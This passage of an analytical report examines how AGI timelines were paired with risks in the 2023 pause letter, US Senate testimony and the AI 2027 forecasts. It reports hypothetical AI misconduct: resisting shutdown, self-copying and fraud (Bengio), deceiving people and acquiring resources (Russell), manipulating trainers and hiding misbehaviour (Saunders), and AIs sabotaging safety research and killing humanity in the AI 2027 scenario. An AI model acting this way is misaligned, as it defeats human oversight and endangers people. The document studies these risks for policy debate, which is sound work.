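The FAQ, which the institute published on 31 March, partly fills the gap. It distinguishes current systems from AGI, which it defines as systems "competitive with humanity's best at almost any task". The institute assumes that AGI is possible and will arrive "sooner than many expected", but admits it could be wrong. This gives a rough timeline for AGI but doesn't explain why AGI would have harmful aims or how it would prevail. For readers who still think AGI is hype, the institute cites the misuse of existing systems, such as a drug-design model that researchers had used to generate biochemical weapons.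 The FAQ also carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect the signatories' views, so it doesn't establish what they thought they were signing.

### Signatories and critics

Many signatories shared only some of the letter's worries. For an MIT course paper, Struckman and Kupiec sent 143 emails to early signatories and received 37 contributions. Most of the people they interviewed mentioned job displacement, but a large majority did not, in one respondent's words, "envision the apocalyptic scenario that some parts of the document warn about". Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed the letter even though he "disagreed with almost every line".

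Some signatories clearly distinguished automation from takeover. Samuel Tenka, a doctoral student at MIT, said that AI was not "anywhere near human cognition" but that in many jobs it only needed to be good enough. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, worried about humanity's survival and argued that even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind would be reason enough not to build powerful AI. The sample is too small and self-selected to show how common each view was among the more than 27,000 people who signed, but it does show that not all of them expected a takeover.

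Two prominent signatories made similar distinctions in public. Bengio thought the likely danger was malicious or careless people misusing these tools and their successors in the coming years. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, said he was "not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Human extinction threat ‘overblown’ says AI sage Marcus*. He worried more about companies building systems they could not control very well.

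Critics thought the mixture did harm. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* contrasts each of the letter's speculative dangers with a present problem. It points to people trusting wrong answers rather than floods of deliberate propaganda. The news site CNET, for example, had found errors in 41 of 77 financial articles drafted with an automated tool. The newsletter also points to companies using artists' work without payment rather than the end of all jobs, and to attackers hijacking AI assistants, which requires no leap in AI capability, rather than the loss of civilisation.

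In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) supported some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking synthetic media. But they argued that talk of imagined "powerful digital minds" drew attention away from the exploitation of workers, data theft and concentrated power. They went too far in writing that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, since the drafters asked about propaganda and proposed liability for harm caused by AI. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whose work the drafters also cited, defended the letter, telling Reuters it was sensible to consider events that seem unlikely but would be devastating.

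The critics were right that harm from existing systems is not evidence of a coming takeover, but it doesn't count against one either. A reader can accept everything they wrote about CNET and underpaid workers and still find Carlsmith's argument persuasive.

Some retellings added premises that the drafters had left out. Kahn wrote that the letter raised the prospect of current systems "being on the path to superintelligence", but that connecting premise is his own. The word "superintelligence" appears in the letter only as the title of Bostrom's book. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) recalls the letter as a call to pause before "runaway AI destroyed humanity" and observes that humans are still around. The letter set no date, so this observation does not count against it. The article also describes the claim that AI will eliminate all jobs as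 a later retreat by people who had once predicted extinction, but the drafters had already asked about jobs in the letter.

### What the organisers said later

In September 2023, Tegmark cited a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2026 and another, from the forecasting site Metaculus, that superintelligence would follow within a year, as Albergotti reported in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (2023). He connected the two forecasts by saying that once machines could do AI research better than people, "enormous further improvements" would come very quickly, which is Good's intelligence explosion.

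Tegmark used "AGI" in two senses. Early in the interview, he meant a system that had mastered language and common knowledge well enough to fool a human, and he said GPT-4 was already such a system. Later he meant machines that outdo people at AI research. Only the second sense fits his argument about rapid improvement, and he did not say which sense applied to the prediction of 2026. His argument that AI is dangerous relied mainly on Alan Turing's 1951 warning that people should expect to lose control to machines that outsmart them. He added that he did not know when any of this would happen.

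The historian Yuval Noah Harari, another signatory, gave a timeframe for the loss of control itself. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), he warned that without action people might lose their planet to "an alien intelligence" within "a few years". The timeframe and the danger concern the same AI, but he gave no evidence for the timeframe.

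The Future of Life Institute's emphasis has changed over time. In *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024), the institute's executive director, marked the first anniversary of the 2023 letter with a list of risks that ranged from misinformation and terrorism to automation "condemning millions to economic disempowerment". The list did not mention takeover, although it ended with "many more". He also argued for caution on grounds that don't depend on a timeline, because developers do not know what the next generation of AI will be able to do. The institute's 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI company employees who published a letter in July 2026 asked for tools to pace development, not for an immediate slowdown.

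## Testimony to the US Congress, 2023 to 2026

Witnesses before Congress are more accountable for the dates they give than signatories of an open letter. They often speak under oath, legislators can ask what they meant, and many submit written statements too long to read aloud in the few minutes they have to speak. Five witnesses at hearings of the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, in July 2023 and September 2024, gave or reported dates for future AI, but they had different kinds of AI in mind. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, changed the meaning of their dates when he restated them at both hearings.

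### A near date for a different harm

The clearest near-term date given at the 2023 hearing was for people misusing AI, not for AI takeover. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), by the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, divided AI's risks into three groups by time. Short-term risks, such as bias and misinformation, came from systems that already existed or soon would. Medium-term risks would arrive in two to three years, when AI might be good enough at science and engineering for people to use it for mass destruction, especially through biology. Long-term risks would come from much more autonomous systems and, at the extreme, included a threat to humanity as a whole. Amodei gave no date for the long-term risks and called them "abstract and distant". He didn't assign job losses to any one group because he thought they would probably take a different form in each period.

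Amodei had two kinds of evidence for the medium-term date. The first was growth in the inputs to AI. He estimated that developers were using two to five times as many chips each year to train a model, that chips doubled in speed every one to two years, and that algorithms roughly doubled in efficiency every year. He suggested multiplying the three together, which gives growth of roughly six to twenty times a year. The second was a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts. They found that the AI of 2023 could supply some of the specialist knowledge needed for a biological attack, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated from this to systems that could supply all of it.

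The extrapolation is hard to check. Growth in computing does not show how much more of it an AI would need to fill in the missing steps, and Amodei described the study only in outline, offering senators the details in private. But the date he gave and the danger he warned of concern the same AI, a very good scientific assistant used by someone malicious. It would not need aims of its own or the ability to do most jobs. His proposal for compulsory safety tests also separated misuse from loss of control. Tests for misuse in areas such as biology would have top priority, and other tests could begin to measure whether autonomous systems can escape control.

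### From human-level to superhuman

Unlike Amodei, Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, estimated when AI that might escape human control could arrive. He began with "human-level AI", meaning AI "comparable to or stronger than humans on most cognitive tasks." He had once expected it to take between a few decades and a century, but by 2023 he thought it could plausibly arrive within a few years to a couple of decades. He reported that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, agreed. He had changed his mind mainly because of ChatGPT, which had improved far more than he expected with more data and computing power. He acknowledged that AI still lacked some aspects of reasoning, but his own research led him to think a breakthrough could be close.

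Bengio then gave a reason to expect human-level AI to become superhuman. A program that works on principles like those of human intelligence would also have the advantages of a computer. It could learn from many sources at once on connected machines, copy itself, and last indefinitely. ChatGPT had taken a few months to absorb text that would take tens of thousands of human lifetimes to read. Unlike Good's intelligence explosion, this premise does not require AI to do AI research.

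The step from human-level to superhuman AI is also smaller than it sounds. Bengio called AI superhuman if it surpassed human intelligence "in most cognitive tasks", and his definition of human-level AI already included systems stronger than people at most of them, so one system could be both. This makes the step easier to accept, but it also means that his superhuman AI might be much less capable than a superintelligence.

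To show the danger, he imagined a superhuman AI with exceptional programming and hacking skills, internet access and a bank account. He asked whether it would be impossible for this AI to copy itself to other computers, make money by fraud, pay people to carry out tasks, manipulate elections or design biological weapons. He argued only that nobody could confidently rule out its success. That is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that such an AI would defeat governments trying to stop it.

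He also explained why an AI might have harmful aims. It could conclude that it will not achieve the goal people gave it if they switch it off, and so resist being switched off. He compared setting a goal to drafting a contract, because nobody can list every circumstance in advance, and the other party can follow the wording while defeating the purpose.

Bengio wrote that loss of control "could emerge in as little as a few years" and that there was "a significant probability" of superhuman AI within the same time. His forecast and his warning therefore both concern superhuman AI. He described how it would follow from human-level AI but did not estimate how long that would take, so his date for superhuman AI depends on his date for human-level AI and on an assumption that the gap between them is short.

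Bengio listed four factors that together make major harm possible: who has access to powerful AI, whether its goals match people's, how much intellectual power it has, and how much it can affect the world. A forecast of when AI will become superhuman covers only intellectual power, so on his account even an accurate one would not predict when a takeover would happen. Governments could still limit access, for example, or restrict what AI systems can do online. Bengio argued for urgency because governments would probably need more than five years to put such protections in place, so a serious chance of human-level AI within five years would be reason enough to start.

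### Urgency without a forecast

The third witness, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, used the most demanding definition of AGI. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, defined it as machines that "match or exceed human capabilities in every relevant dimension". Such machines, like AI that can do all work, would already have much of the ability needed for a takeover.

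Russell warned that this same AI, if given a badly specified objective, could deceive people, acquire resources and prevent interference to achieve it. He added that language models might have picked up human-like goals by imitating human writing, and that nobody could tell what those goals were. He cited the 1951 warning from Turing that Tegmark would repeat two months later. Russell also expected AGI to eliminate many traditional jobs quickly, but set this aside as not directly related to the hearing's focus on regulation. He treated unemployment and loss of control as separate problems, although the same machines would cause both.

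Russell cited other people's forecasts for AGI but gave no date of his own. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would not be surprised to see "something like AGI or AGI-like in the next decade", Hinton estimated 5 to 20 years, and an unnamed researcher thought AGI was possible "from now onwards". Russell did not say whether they meant machines that equal humans at everything, and "AGI-like" suggests that Hassabis meant something looser. Russell doubted that more data and computing power would be enough. He thought AGI needed several conceptual breakthroughs, including a way for AI to plan over long periods, and he considered their timing very difficult to predict.

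Russell's case for acting early relied on an episode from physics. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next morning Leo Szilard read about the speech, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that a great expert can be badly wrong about timing, but it is not evidence that AGI is close, since experts have also expected many inventions too soon. Russell concluded only that it is better to prepare early and have time to spare than to prepare too late. That argument does not depend on a forecast of automation, and it is about the same kind of AI throughout.

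### "Superhuman AI. Superhuman AI."

Blumenthal began the hearing with a fairly accurate account of Amodei's estimate. He told the witnesses that "a number of you" had put "some of the biological, most severe dangers" two years away, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). The estimate was Amodei's alone, and he had written two to three years, but Blumenthal correctly applied it to biological dangers.

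In the second round of questions, he turned to "superhuman AI." He thought all three witnesses agreed that it was "perhaps just a couple of years away," not decades. He said they had described it in terms of viruses and toxic chemicals, but to him the phrase suggested AI that could act "on its own." Such an AI, he said, might create a pandemic virus, decide that Joe Biden should not be the next president, or poison Washington's water supply.

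Blumenthal's restatement kept Amodei's date of two to three years but applied it to a different kind of AI. Amodei had warned about people using AI as a tool, whereas Blumenthal described an AI that chose its own targets. He had some basis for the change, because Bengio had written that superhuman AI might be only a few years away. But Blumenthal presented this early scenario as the view of all three witnesses. Bengio had called it a significant probability and had also allowed for a couple of decades, and Russell had given no date.

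Blumenthal then asked whether countermeasures were within human reach. The question did not require the witnesses to comment on the date, but two of them corrected it. Amodei said the biological risks were likely in two to three years, while he thought the risks of "truly autonomous models" were further off but "might not be a whole lot more than that." Bengio said that there was a lot of uncertainty and that "it could also be a couple of decades". Russell discussed research and regulation but did not address the date. The corrections came within minutes of the mistake, but Blumenthal did not address them before handing over to Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican.

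Amodei's answers made autonomous AI seem nearer than his written statement had. When Hawley asked about computer chips made in Taiwan, Amodei argued that moving production to the United States would be too slow, taking perhaps five to seven years. He gave two to three years for "very scary applications" and "maybe not much longer than that for truly autonomous AI." Near the end of the hearing he was more cautious, placing the risk of AI copying itself without permission "some unspecified period" after the biological risks.

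Nothing in his written statement supports the shorter gap. Anthropic's study was about biology, and the growth in chips and algorithms does not show when AI will be able to act independently. His closest thing to evidence was a remark about AutoGPT, software that let chatbots take actions on the internet. He said it was not very effective yet but might be "a taste of the future". He kept biological misuse and loss of control apart throughout, but some of the urgency in his argument about chip factories came from an estimate he had not explained.

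### "As smart as humans or perhaps far smarter"

In September 2024 the subcommittee heard from people who had worked in or helped to oversee AI companies. One was Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University who had sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024) described AGI as "AI that is roughly as smart as a human". She reported that many people at the companies building AGI thought they could achieve it within 10 or 20 years, and that some thought it could take as little as one to three.

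These are other people's forecasts, which Toner cited to show senators how seriously the companies took them. Her testimony is strong evidence of what insiders believed, since she knew many of them and could point to the billions of dollars they were spending. It is weaker evidence of when AGI will arrive, because people who think AGI is achievable are more likely to take jobs building it.

In her statement, she attributed most of the danger to a more capable AI. She wrote that many chief executives and respected experts believe that if people build AI "smarter than us", they may well be unable to control it. The result could be extinction, or people could gradually hand over decisions to machines until they find that they no longer control their future.

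In her spoken testimony, she told the senators that many insiders expected to build computers "as smart as humans or perhaps far smarter than humans" and believed this "could lead to literal human extinction" (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). The date she had just given was for AI as smart as humans, but most of the fear concerns AI that is far smarter. She linked the two levels of ability only with the words "or perhaps".

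If she had meant only AI about as smart as a person, her warning would be that insiders expect such AI within 10 or 20 years, or possibly one to three, and think it could lead to extinction. The timeline fits, but the danger needs an explanation, because it isn't obvious how AI no smarter than people would overcome all of them. Very large numbers of copies might be able to.

If Toner had meant only AI that is far smarter than people, her warning would be that insiders think such AI could lead to extinction and that she cannot say when it will arrive. She came close to saying this when she told the senators, both in writing and in person, that she did not know "how long we have to prepare for smarter-than-human AI".

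In her spoken warning, she moves from one kind of AI to another without saying so. Her written statement partly fills that gap. A footnote to her description of superintelligence quotes a 2024 article in *Science* by Bengio and others, who see no fundamental reason for progress to stop at human ability. They point out that AI can act faster than people, absorb more knowledge and run as millions of copies. They also want society to take seriously the possibility that AI will outperform people "across many critical domains" within this decade or the next. The footnote provides a premise connecting the two kinds of AI and a rough date for the more dangerous one. But it does not indicate how quickly AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and few people listening to the hearing would have known the footnote was there.

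The distinction matters to a senator deciding whether extinction is a danger of the next three years or of some unknown later time. When Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough about safety, Toner's answer depended on timing. She had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions were correct, and was "somewhat less concerned" if they were not. Toner might still reply that the distinction does not matter much, since she wrote that arguments over definitions often derail discussions of AGI and that for policy today "nailing down the perfect definition is not what matters." She was right about her own proposals, which were transparency rules, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. She noted that these would also help with the AI that already existed, and Congress could adopt all of them without settling on a date for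 AGI.

### Three years to AI that can do most jobs

William Saunders, who had worked on safety research at OpenAI for three years, was the only one of the five to give a timeline for AI defined by the jobs it could do. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) quotes the definition of AGI from OpenAI's Charter, which Saunders explained as systems that could "do most jobs that humans can do" and act on their own over long periods. He thought it plausible that someone could build one "in as little as three years", or by September 2027.

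Saunders drew his main evidence from an international computer science competition that he had spent years training for as a teenager. OpenAI's newest system, o1, had just advanced from a level that would not qualify to one that would win a gold medal, and had done better than he had. This was a striking sign of progress in programming but much weaker evidence about teaching, sales or law, and he acknowledged that "significant gaps" remained.

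He warned that AGI would radically change employment, that it could carry out cyberattacks by itself or help create new biological weapons, and that foreign governments would want to steal it. He also warned that nobody knew how to keep AGI under control. Trainers reward an AI when it appears to be doing the right thing, but this would stop working if the AI could manipulate them or hide its misbehaviour until after release.

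His testimony would hardly change if he described one kind of AI throughout. He would be saying that AI able to do most jobs with little supervision could exist within three years, and that it could attack computer networks, help people make weapons and deceive its trainers. A listener could still question each of these claims about that kind of AI. For instance, an AI could do most jobs without knowing any virology, although one that outperformed professional programmers would probably be good at hacking.

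Saunders's testimony would be much weaker if it concerned only a superhuman strategic actor. A gold medal in programming is almost no evidence of when AI could defeat organised human opposition, and an AI that fools its trainers is still far from being able to do so. Saunders did not claim otherwise. His statement mentions extinction only in an appendix, which reproduces an open letter he signed with other AI company employees. The letter lists loss of control of autonomous AI, "potentially resulting in human extinction", among several risks and gives no date. Readers who conclude from his testimony that extinction could be three years away have combined the timeline in the main text with the risk in the appendix.

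Saunders's testimony also gave a partial check on Amodei's forecast about biology, fourteen months after Amodei made it. Saunders said that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and that it was the first OpenAI system to show steps towards this kind of risk. The capability he described was a move in the direction Amodei had predicted, but fell well short of supplying everything an attacker would need.

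The other two witnesses, Margaret Mitchell and David Evan Harris, gave no date for AGI in their opening statements, which concentrated on how companies were already building and releasing AI. Before any of the witnesses spoke, Blumenthal had said that AGI as smart as people, or smarter, was no longer far off, and that "one to three years has been the latest prediction". Toner gave the same figures in her written statement, but wrote that only some insiders held this view and that many others expected 10 or 20 years.

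Blumenthal then said that "we know" AI as smart as human beings can deceive and manipulate people and have "a mind of its own when it comes to warfare". In 2023 he had taken a date given for one kind of AI and applied it to another. This time he kept roughly the level of intelligence that Toner had described, but attributed independent aims to the AI. Human-level AI might have such aims, but nobody knew that it would, and neither Toner nor Saunders had said that it would.

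### Does a shortage of time explain the gaps?

Witnesses have only a few minutes for their opening remarks, so a fair critic should expect omissions. In the best example, Bengio's spoken statement gave a date for human-level intelligence and warned about "loss of control of superhuman AIs", with no argument connecting the two. A listener could reasonably have accused him of changing the subject. His written statement contains the argument and his reasons for thinking that AI might resist being switched off.

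The defence works less well for Toner, whose written testimony made the connection only in one quotation in a footnote. Saunders hardly needs it, because he read out his written statement almost word for word and it was already consistent. Amodei has the opposite problem, because he implied more urgency about autonomous AI in conversation than in writing.

Limited time explains why the witnesses left out evidence better than it explains why they left out a premise, which each could have stated in about ten seconds. Bengio could not have gone through the advantages of digital computers in a short speech, but he could have said that he expected human-level AI to become superhuman soon afterwards, because it could learn faster than people and copy itself. Toner could have said that the dates were for AI as smart as humans and that nobody knew how long the next step would take.

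Fuller written statements do not prevent confusion either. Blumenthal said he had read the 2023 witnesses' testimony, which included Amodei's three separate groups of risks and Bengio's range of up to two decades. He still told them that they all expected superhuman AI in a couple of years.

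## The AI 2027 forecasters' separate dates for each capability

Bengio and Toner both warned senators that AI might go from human-level to superhuman, but neither estimated how long that would take. The AI Futures Project, a research group, has published such estimates since April 2025, when it released *AI 2027*, a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that builds superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work and wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

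In the AI 2027 scenario, AI systems take over OpenBrain's coding in early 2027 and then the rest of its research. Each generation is better at building the next, and by December they are superintelligent. Staff find signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the company keeps racing, the AIs gradually come to run everything, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer way of building AI, which works.

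In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland gave a two-step argument for the dates. He said AI could fully automate coding by 2026 or early 2027, and AGI could follow within months or a year because AI would then be doing the research that improves AI. His argument puts dates on the stages of the intelligence explosion that Good described.

The year in the title was Kokotajlo's median for AGI when the group began writing in early 2024, but by publication he had moved it to 2028. *Introducing AI 2027*, the announcement on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". One of the story's technical supplements, *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, gives three overall forecasts for the automation of coding alone, with medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033. Two of the ranges extend beyond 2050. The forecasters still thought 2027 was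 one of the most likely single years for AGI, which is compatible with thinking it would probably come later. Moving the story to another year would also have taken a lot of work.

### The milestones

The forecasters mostly avoid the term "AGI" in their modelling and date narrower milestones instead. These are the main ones in the AI Futures Model, which they published in December 2025:

- **Automated Coder (AC):** an AI that can do all of an AI company's coding. The company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
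- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** an AI that can do all of the company's AI research, including deciding which experiments to run and what the results mean.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. For the model, this means it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs if it appeared today with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.
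- **Artificial superintelligence (ASI):** an AI that is further above the best humans than they are above the median professional, by a factor of two, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

An Automated Coder does only part of the work of AI research. A Superhuman AI Researcher is what this report calls research-automating AI, and TED-AI is close to labour-automating AI, at least for work done at a computer. None of the definitions requires an AI to have its own aims, so even a superintelligence would not necessarily be a strategic actor.

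Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog have objected that these definitions are still loose. One pointed out that no company will face a choice between its programmers and its AI, so two people could disagree about whether an Automated Coder exists and have no way to settle it. Another complained that "virtually all" could mean almost anything. One of the forecasters acknowledged the weaknesses of the Automated Coder definition, said they had considered alternatives and found them worse, and asked for a better idea.

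### From coding to superintelligence

For the original story, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumed that AI would automate coding in March 2027 and estimated what would happen next. The starting point was a "superhuman coder", a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. This AI had to match the company's best programmer while working 30 times as fast, and the company had to be able to run 30 times as many copies of it as it had researchers.

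The AI 2027 forecasters estimated how many years human researchers would need to reach each later milestone without AI's help or extra computing power, and how much AI would speed them up. They thought superhuman coders would make coding about 100 times faster but research as a whole only five times faster, because people would still have to choose experiments and wait for the results. They thought a superhuman AI researcher would make research 25 times faster, and a superintelligent one 250 times faster.

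Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimate was that people working without AI would need about 19 years to get from the superhuman AI researcher to the superintelligent one. The same work would take nine months at 25 times the normal speed and less than one month at 250 times. They assumed the speed would rise gradually from 25 to 250 times, which put the milestones four months apart. Their median estimates for all the steps add up to more than a century of human research, which they expected AI to complete in about thirteen months.

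The AI Futures Model replaced this method with one that also allows for growth in computing power. It has three stages.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder. In the December version, the forecasters based its date on METR's measurements of "time horizon", which is how long human experts take to do the software tasks that AI can complete. They extended the trend to the length they thought full automation would require, and adjusted for slower growth in chips and staff and for the help that AI already gives researchers.

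In the second stage, AI acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. The forecasters treat this separately from coding because a company with unlimited coding would soon run short of computing power for experiments, and better taste gets more out of each experiment.

The third stage is a possible intelligence explosion. Better research taste produces useful research faster, that research makes AI software more efficient, and more efficient software produces AI with better taste. Lifland said that two numbers largely determine whether this loop speeds up. Making software ten times as efficient improves research taste by a factor of 10 to the power *M*, but requires the company to multiply its accumulated research by 10 to the power *beta*. If *M* is larger than *beta*, progress keeps accelerating even without more chips or better coding. If *M*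 is smaller, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them.

With Lifland's median settings, *M* is slightly too small for doublings of research speed to get faster. If only taste were improving, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before. But he was very unsure of the settings, and the doublings got faster in 38% of his simulations. Extra computing power can also help AI reach superintelligence when this loop is too weak on its own.

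| Forecast | When AI automates coding | Time from there to superintelligence | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* story, April 2025 | March 2027 | 9 months | Not applicable (a single scenario) |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | March 2027 (assumed) | About 13 months | 80% interval from 3 months to over 70 years |
| Model with Lifland's settings, December 2025 | Late 2030 | About 5 years | 26% chance of under 1 year, 43% of under 3 |
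| Lifland's overall view, December 2025 | 2032 | About 2 years | 30% chance of under 1 year, 60% of under 3 |
| Kokotajlo's overall view, December 2025 | Around the end of 2029 | About 18 months | Wide, but with more weight on fast takeoffs than in the model |
| Model with Kokotajlo's settings, April 2026 | June 2028 | About 1 year | 1.75 years with Lifland's estimate of how fast taste improves |

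The first two rows start from the superhuman coder and the others from the easier Automated Coder, so part of the difference comes from the definitions. Lifland also expected a much faster takeoff than his model produced, because the model left out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

These intervals differ from the gaps between the median dates. In January 2026, Lifland's medians for the Automated Coder and TED-AI were about three years apart, although he expected the full progression from the Automated Coder to superintelligence to take about two. The figures differ because he expects takeoff to be slower if the Automated Coder arrives later. If AI needs a great deal of computing power to automate coding, it will probably need a great deal more to become superintelligent.

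### How much of the takeoff estimate is judgement

The main technical objection to the takeoff step is that it depends on quantities nobody has measured. In the 2025 version, the worst of these was how many years people would need for each advance without AI. For the last advance, from a superintelligent researcher to general superintelligence, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a median of 95 years and an 80% interval from 2.4 years to a million. Lifland told AXRP that these estimates were the method's biggest weakness, since it was hard even to know how to ask people about them.

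The forecasters have largely accepted the objection. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the takeoff forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement, which they considered unavoidable because there was too little evidence to extrapolate from. They also rebuilt the calculation around quantities that people in AI companies know something about, such as how much better the best researcher's taste is than the median researcher's. They then used AI's progress through the human range in other fields to estimate how quickly it would move through this one.

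This is an improvement because researchers can at least try to measure research taste, but it doesn't yet settle much. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's estimate of how quickly AI improves at research taste was 3.0 and Lifland's was 2.1. Lifland called this by far the most important setting for takeoff, and changing it alone lengthened Kokotajlo's interval from 1 year to 1.75 years.

The model has also left out practical delays. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added one, the time a company needs to train a new AI model before it can benefit from a better algorithm. This made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the update, suspected that there were other such delays, so he set a minimum takeoff length of six months in a quarter of his simulations. He also set maximum lengths in many simulations, because the model still ignored AI's potential to speed up chip production.

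Another error affected the forecast for coding but not the takeoff. The 2025 timelines model assumed that an AI that doubled research speed would double the pace of progress indefinitely. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so the same help produces less progress later. Fixing this was one reason the December model gave later dates.

The date for coding automation can also depend heavily on whether time horizons are assumed to grow faster than exponentially. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that this assumption alone could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In part of their 2025 model, the forecasters had assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the last. At that rate, even infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. If the first takes 4.5 months,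 the time horizon becomes infinite within 45 months, whether it starts at an hour or a second.

Lifland's defence is that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so its time horizon must become infinite. That is a good reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth at some point, but it doesn't show when. When the podcast's host, Daniel Filan, asked whether someone with different intuitions could just as legitimately choose 2045, Lifland said this was "an unavoidable problem currently with timelines forecasting."

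### The forecasts of 2026

The forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists their January 2026 medians for TED-AI as December 2030 for Kokotajlo and January 2035 for Lifland. Both are later than their AGI medians when *AI 2027* came out, which were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland.

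By April they had moved back towards earlier dates. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their TED-AI medians also moved about a year and a half earlier, to roughly mid-2029 and mid-2033. Kokotajlo had concluded that time horizons were doubling every four months, and Lifland every four and a half, down from their earlier estimate of five and a half. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he reduced the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

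Lifland required a time horizon of 125 years for an Automated Coder. Using his figure would delay Kokotajlo's forecast for that capability by only fourteen months, because both of them assume that time horizons will grow faster and faster.

A reader of a forum copy of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* asked whether the TED-AI charts meant even odds, by July 2029, of AI that could match an expert mechanical engineer at every cognitive task, including designing a robot good enough to win a university competition, and was told "Yes."

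In August the forecasters reported that their timelines had become slightly shorter. They had added two ways to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up programmers. METR had argued in February that measures like uplift would give much tighter estimates than time horizons.

In the simplest version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimated that AI had doubled programmers' speed, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that full automation would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. The gain would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19. That would take a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028. But the starting figure is uncertain. METR had found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times in one study, though it believed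 this was too low, and Anthropic's staff had estimated 4 times in an internal survey.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. Their agreement is weaker support than three independent measurements would be, because he chose the inputs to all of them. The forecasters acknowledge that they could have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing the inputs. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which Halstead reduced to 60%.

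According to a reader who copied figures from the project's website into the comments on the AI Futures Project's August update, Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was now November 2028, with a 23% chance that it would arrive by the end of 2027. The reader noticed that Kokotajlo's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher was a month later, in December 2028, although an AI that matches top experts at virtually everything should already be able to do AI research. This small oddity is a reason not to read much into differences of a month or two.

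The August dates also assume that AI development goes "as fast as is technically feasible", with no government intervention to slow it down, for example. The forecasters admitted that they had not been clear about this before. Their supplementary materials implied that they had allowed for such delays, but some of them had assumed there would be none. The August dates are therefore not quite comparable with those from January and April, and anyone who expects governments to slow development would expect later dates. As of 24 November 2026, the AI Futures Project had not updated its timelines again.

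### Twenty questions' worth of "AGI"

The January post, which the forecasters wrote to correct newspaper reports, includes a graph of the median dates they have given for AGI since 2018. They use "AGI" to mean TED-AI, but many of the earlier statements used for the graph were about something else.

Kokotajlo's first figure, 2070, comes from the 30% chance he gave in 2018 to "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. His next, 2050, comes from a 40% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2040. The figure for November 2020 is 2030, from his statement that there was about a 50% chance that "the point of no return" would happen by then. The figure for November 2023 is his median for when AI could automate 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote, and the one for April 2025 is his median for the intelligence explosion. Lifland's series starts with a forecast of "transformative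 AI", meaning AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's.

The forecasters quote or describe most of the original statements, explain how they converted years into points on the graph, and say that the two earliest medians for Kokotajlo are guesses from a single probability. They also warn that the 2018 question might count as answered before TED-AI exists, but say Kokotajlo understood it at the time to mean something similar to TED-AI. They give no such warning about the point of no return, remote jobs or the intelligence explosion.

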